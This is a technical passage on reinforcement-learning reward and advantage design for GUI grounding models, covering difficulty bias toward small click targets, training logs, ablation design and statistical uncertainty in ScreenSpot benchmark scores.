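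The hit reward checks only the centre of the predicted box, so it does not penalize the box for shrinking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GRPO favours smaller boxes because they more often sit on the core of the target. The overlap reward more directly affects box size, because a model that is unsure of the target's exact position can gain by drawing a larger box. Overlap is the area the predicted and target boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a target is 40 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the right height but its centre is 10 pixels too far right. The overlap is 0.60 if the predicted box is 40 pixels wide and 0.67 if it is 60 pixels wide.

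Adding the two rewards together did not reliably fix this, because one of them could still dominate. Zhou and colleagues then added a third reward for matching the box's edges:

$$
R_{\text{box}}=\frac{4}{e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4},\qquad e_j=\frac{1}{1-\delta_j}
$$

$\delta_j$ is the distance between the predicted and labelled edge, divided by the image's width for the left and right edges and by its height for the top and bottom edges. With all three rewards, accuracy and overlap improved, and the sizes of the predicted boxes moved closer to the labelled ones.

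The edge reward failed when they used it alone, because the model stopped producing answers in the correct format. They suspect the reward gives too much credit to poor predictions. A box of the right size a tenth of the screen's width from the target still scores about 0.95. Avoiding silent groups is therefore not enough if a hit and a miss earn nearly the same reward.

GUI-G2's second part penalises boxes of the wrong size, but after a clear miss the model can still raise this part of the reward by enlarging the box. Suppose the predicted box has the correct width of 32 pixels but is centred 100 pixels to the right of the snap-to-grid icon. $R_{\text{cover}}$ is then 0.008. Widening the box to 200 pixels around the same centre raises $R_{\text{cover}}$ to 0.44, although the click still misses by the same distance. In a group of eight such misses, the widest boxes could get the largest advantages.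 Tang and colleagues' ablations measure accuracy but not box size, so a developer who uses this reward should also track the width and height of the predicted boxes. Models that answer with a single point, as in *VISTA* and UI-AGILE, cannot raise their reward in this way.

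## Testing whether small targets have gained

A correction for difficulty bias should give small targets more influence on training, and the trained model should then hit more of them on screens it has not seen. Researchers can check the first effect in the training log, but they have to test the model on new screens to check the second.

### What to log during training

Averages over a whole batch hide what happens to small targets. A developer should sort the training prompts into about four bands by target size and log each band separately. A good measure of size is the box's shorter side in pixels after resizing, because it describes the image the model receives and does not make a long, thin link look easy. Each band needs the following records:

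- The number of groups with zero hits, one hit and so on, up to eight.
- The share of silent groups, with separate figures for all-miss and all-hit groups, as in the training curves in *VISTA*. With a graded reward these groups may not be silent, so the log should also include their $\sigma$.
- The band's share of the total update. A cheap estimate is the sum of the absolute advantages, each multiplied by any difficulty weight. With hit rewards, the mean absolute advantage in a group is $2\sigma$ under GRPO and $2\sigma^2$ with the mean-only advantage, so this estimate matches the earlier formulas for prompts with equal contrast.
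- The average response length of hits and of misses, and the share of answers that the software cannot read as a click.

Unreadable answers count as misses, so they can make targets look harder than they are. *VISTA* reports that the reward for valid coordinates became unstable when training compared answers across crops without adding a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are, and found that it fell as the reward rose. If entropy falls early, more groups may soon stop providing a training signal.

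The table lists the pattern to expect from each fault.

| Fault | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| Too few small targets in the data | The small band has a normal update per prompt but a low share of the total |
| Small targets that the model always misses | Most groups in the small band have no hits, and this share stays high |
| Low weight for rare hits | One-hit groups have a smaller share of the update than of the mixed groups |
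| Division by σ magnifies trivial differences | All-hit groups with a tiny σ still have a large share of the update |
| Length bias | Misses grow longer than hits, or small targets draw longer responses |
| Screenshots shrunk too far | Hits drop sharply below a certain pixel size and stay rare |
| Wrong labels | Clicks for the same prompt keep landing on one spot outside the box |

If half of the mixed groups have one hit and half have four, the one-hit groups get 40% of the update under GRPO and 30% with the mean-only advantage. For the graded rewards in the earlier panel example, the mean absolute advantage is 0.89 with division by the standard deviation and 0.01 without it, so that fault would be immediately obvious in a log of this value.

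### A test that isolates the cause

To test whether changing the advantage helps, a developer can train four versions of a model, one for each combination of using or omitting division by $\sigma$ and difficulty weights. All four should use the same base model, data, reward, group size, number of training steps and length divisor. The length divisor is easy to overlook because Dr. GRPO removes it together with $\sigma$. The icon accuracies below are made up.

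| | No difficulty weights | Difficulty weights |
|---|---|---|
| Division by σ | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Mean-only | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Here the weights add 3 points with division by $\sigma$ and 4.5 points without it. The division adds 2 points without the weights but only 0.5 points with them. A team that compared ordinary GRPO with only the weighted mean-only version would see a gain of 2.5 points and might credit it to dropping $\sigma$, although that change by itself lowered accuracy by 2 points.

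Each published grounding ablation covers one row of such a table. The GUI-G1 ablation adds weights while keeping the division, and the GUI-C² ablation removes weights from a model trained without the division. Their data, rewards and benchmarks differ, so their results cannot be treated as a single experiment.

Each version also needs its own learning rate, because dropping $\sigma$ shrinks the step. Such settings can matter as much as the correction under test. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO in *GuirlVG*, and accuracy on ScreenSpot fell from 87.4% to 83.9% when they raised the group size from six to eight. Changing only the coefficient of the drift penalty moved accuracy between 83.4% and 85.6%. Dropping $\sigma$ makes that penalty stronger relative to the reward, so the simplest design sets its coefficient to zero in all four versions.

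A fair procedure is to multiply the mean-only advantages by a constant that restores their typical size, then try the same three learning rates for every version. The developer should choose among the rates using separate validation screens, because choosing on the benchmark itself would favor lucky results.

Each version needs several random seeds because runs with identical settings can end with different accuracies. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between seeds, then with three seeds per version, the difference between any two versions has a standard error of 0.8 points. The average effect of the division has a standard error of 0.6 because it compares six runs with six others, and the same 12 runs also measure the effect of the weights. It is harder to establish whether the weights work better without the division. In the example, their effect is 1.5 points larger without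 it, with a standard error of 1.2.

Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter GUI-C² model in about 17 hours on four Nvidia H20 processors. At that speed, 12 tuning runs and 12 final runs would take about 17 days on the same hardware.

### How small gains mislead

A benchmark is a sample of possible instructions, so its scores contain sampling error even when the model's answers are deterministic. If a model hits a share $a$ of $N$ test items, the standard error is

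$$
\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}
$$

An accuracy of 82% on ScreenSpot's 1,272 items has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 2.1 points either way. When Kang and colleagues made their reward less strict about format, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 79.9%, which they count as an improvement, although it amounts to only about nine more correct clicks.

Scores on subsets are much noisier than the overall score. *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*, the benchmark's official results page, lists the number of icon and text targets in each application, and some of these groups are small.

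| Test items | Number | Accuracy assumed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 1,272 | 82% | 1.1 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | 50% | 1.3 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, all icons | 604 | 30% | 1.9 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, smallest quarter of targets | 395 | 30% | 2.3 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, icons in design programs (CAD) | 64 | 30% | 5.7 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, icons in office programs | 53 | 30% | 6.3 |

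ScreenSpot-Pro results usually include separate icon and text scores for each of six fields. The set of office icons is small enough that one extra hit raises its accuracy by 1.9 points, and among 12 scores a large change in one or two is likely by chance. The developer should therefore decide before training which score to judge the result by, such as accuracy on the smallest quarter of targets.

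Reviewers should also check the item count, since an accuracy has to correspond to a whole number of hits. *VISTA* describes a stability test on 250 training examples, which would make every accuracy on the original screenshots a multiple of 0.4%. The reported values of 81.82%, 94.19% and 95.71% instead match 324, 373 and 379 hits out of 396. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), a paper on adapting grounding models at test time, gives a total of 5,749 instructions for UI-Vision, but its counts for the three categories (1,772, 1,772 and 1,935) add up to 5,479.

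A paired comparison uses the test items more efficiently. If both models answer the same items, those that both hit or both miss do not affect the difference in accuracy. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the new model hits and $c$ the number that only the old model hits. The difference is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

$$
\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}
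$$

The table shows three ways in which a new model could gain 13 clicks on ScreenSpot, about as many as GUI-G1's size weights gained.

| Hit only by the new model | Hit only by the old model | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 | 181 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 37 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The first row is roughly what two models with independent errors would produce, and its gain could easily be due to chance. In the last row, the models disagree on only 25 items, and the gain is more than 2.5 times its standard error. Readers cannot distinguish these cases using only the overall accuracies, so a paper should include $b$ and $c$ or, better, the result for every item.

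ScreenSpot has about two instructions per screenshot, and a model that misreads a screenshot may miss more than one target on it. Resampling whole screenshots many times and recalculating the difference each time gives a confidence interval that accounts for these related errors. Neither this method nor a paired test measures variation between training runs, so multiple seeds are still needed.

Overall accuracy can also mask changes on small targets. The leaderboard weights every item equally, and 62% of ScreenSpot-Pro's items are text, so if icons gain 5 points and text loses 3, the overall score rises by less than 0.1 points. Icon scores depend on more than size, because an icon may be hard to recognise as well as small. Separate scores for small and large targets of each type help distinguish the two problems. Better accuracy on small targets of both types suggests more precise clicking,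 while better accuracy on icons of every size suggests better recognition.

### Help at test time

Cropping can raise a score by more than any correction to the objective discussed so far. In GUI-C², the model clicks once, and if its predicted box is small, the software crops the image around that click and runs the model again, up to twice. Li and colleagues report 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro for the full method and 37.0% without cropping. They retrained the model for this comparison, so the 9.4-point difference combines the effects of cropping in training and at test time. Without cropping, GUI-C² scores about the same as GUI-G1-3B, which reached 37.1%. The full method's lead over GUI-G1-3B is therefore poor evidence that its difficulty weights are better.

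Other gains require no change to the model. VISTA-8B scores 65.8% with one answer per screenshot and 72.0% when a method called MVP combines its answers to several views. MVP therefore adds 6.2 points, while *VISTA*'s training adds 2.4 over ordinary GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter version scores 71.6% with MVP, more than the 30-billion-parameter version's 67.0% with a single answer. On ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are larger, MVP adds only 0.1 points to VISTA-8B's score.

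OS-Atlas-7B's scores vary even more widely. It scores 18.9% by itself, and Li and colleagues' benchmark paper reports 48.1% when it is used with ScreenSeekeR, a search method that needs no further training. *MHVF* (2026), which presents another training-free search method, lists the ScreenSeekeR system as OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o as planner, so part of the gain comes from a second, stronger model.

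Repeated cropping and choosing between candidates do not always help icons most. Zhang and colleagues report scores by field for TianXi-Action-7B before and after applying these two corrections. Averaged across fields and weighted by the number of targets, the scores rise from about 27% to 32% for icons and from 67% to 73% for text.

Some methods also train on the test inputs. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* adapts the model on each benchmark's screenshots and instructions, without their labels, before scoring it. Scores obtained this way partly reflect the model's familiarity with those screens.

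Reported scores for untrained models also vary between papers. Zhao and colleagues list Qwen3-VL-8B at 49.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, about 3 to 5 points below *VISTA*'s two figures for it. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, *VISTA* reports 68.6%, while *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which trains agents on screens made by image generators, reports 31.7%. *AutoGUIWorld*'s trained model, AGW-35B, gains 25.4 points to reach 57.1%, which is still below *VISTA*'s figure for the untrained model. Gains measured against another paper's baselines are therefore unreliable.

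All four versions in the proposed experiment should give one answer per full screenshot, at the same resolution and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The leaderboard also uses greedy decoding. The developer can then repeat the test with the same cropping method for every version. If a correction helps only without cropping, it may be adding precision that cropping already provides.

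### ScreenSpot-Pro in late 2026

*GroundAnything* (2026), a paper on faster grounding, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which means it missed 108 targets. Even if all 108 were icons, it would have hit 82% of the icons, whereas OS-Atlas-7B, the best model in the benchmark's original tests, hit 4.0%. By the same reasoning, it must have hit at least 73% of the smallest quarter of targets. The strongest models can therefore now hit very small targets.

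Other high scores rely on cropping or zooming at test time. *MHVF* lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with *GUI-Lens* (2026), which crops the screenshot in stages, and 80.1% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with zooming. On ScreenSpot-v2, *GUI-Lens* reports 96.8%, with icon accuracies between 94.8% and 96.4% on the three platforms. That leaves only about 40 misses, too few to learn much about a new training method.

Results reported separately for icons show improvements from several sources. *Seg2Click* (2026) trains models to mark the clickable pixels of a target and compares base models of different sizes under the same recipe. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) presents SPARK, which selects parts of a screenshot to examine more closely at test time.

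| Comparison on ScreenSpot-Pro | Overall | Icons | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoGUIWorld*: before and after training | 31.7% → 57.1% | 16.2% → 32.9% | 41.2% → 72.0% |
| *Seg2Click*: 0.8 → 9 billion parameters | 44.3% → 55.2% | +16.7 points | +7.4 points |
| *GroundAnything*: baseline → parallel decoding | 65.3% → 76.0% | CAD: 48.4% → 71.9% | – |
| SPARK: Qwen3-VL without and with focusing | – | CAD: 14.1% → 40.6% | – |

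The text gain for *Seg2Click* can be inferred from its overall and icon gains. Icons improved more than twice as much as text when only the size of the model changed, so a narrower gap between icons and text is not a sign that training has corrected difficulty bias. In *AutoGUIWorld*, icon accuracy doubled but text gained nearly twice as many points as icons, so which type gained more depends on whether gains are measured in points or relative to the starting accuracy.

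None of these comparisons varies only the training objective, so they cannot show whether dividing by $\sigma$ or adding difficulty weights helps small targets. With SPARK, Qwen3-VL hit 26 of the 64 CAD icons instead of 9, which shows that a low icon score can understate what a model can recognise. Correcting the objective might teach a model to find such icons in a single pass over the full screenshot, and the four-version experiment could measure that directly.
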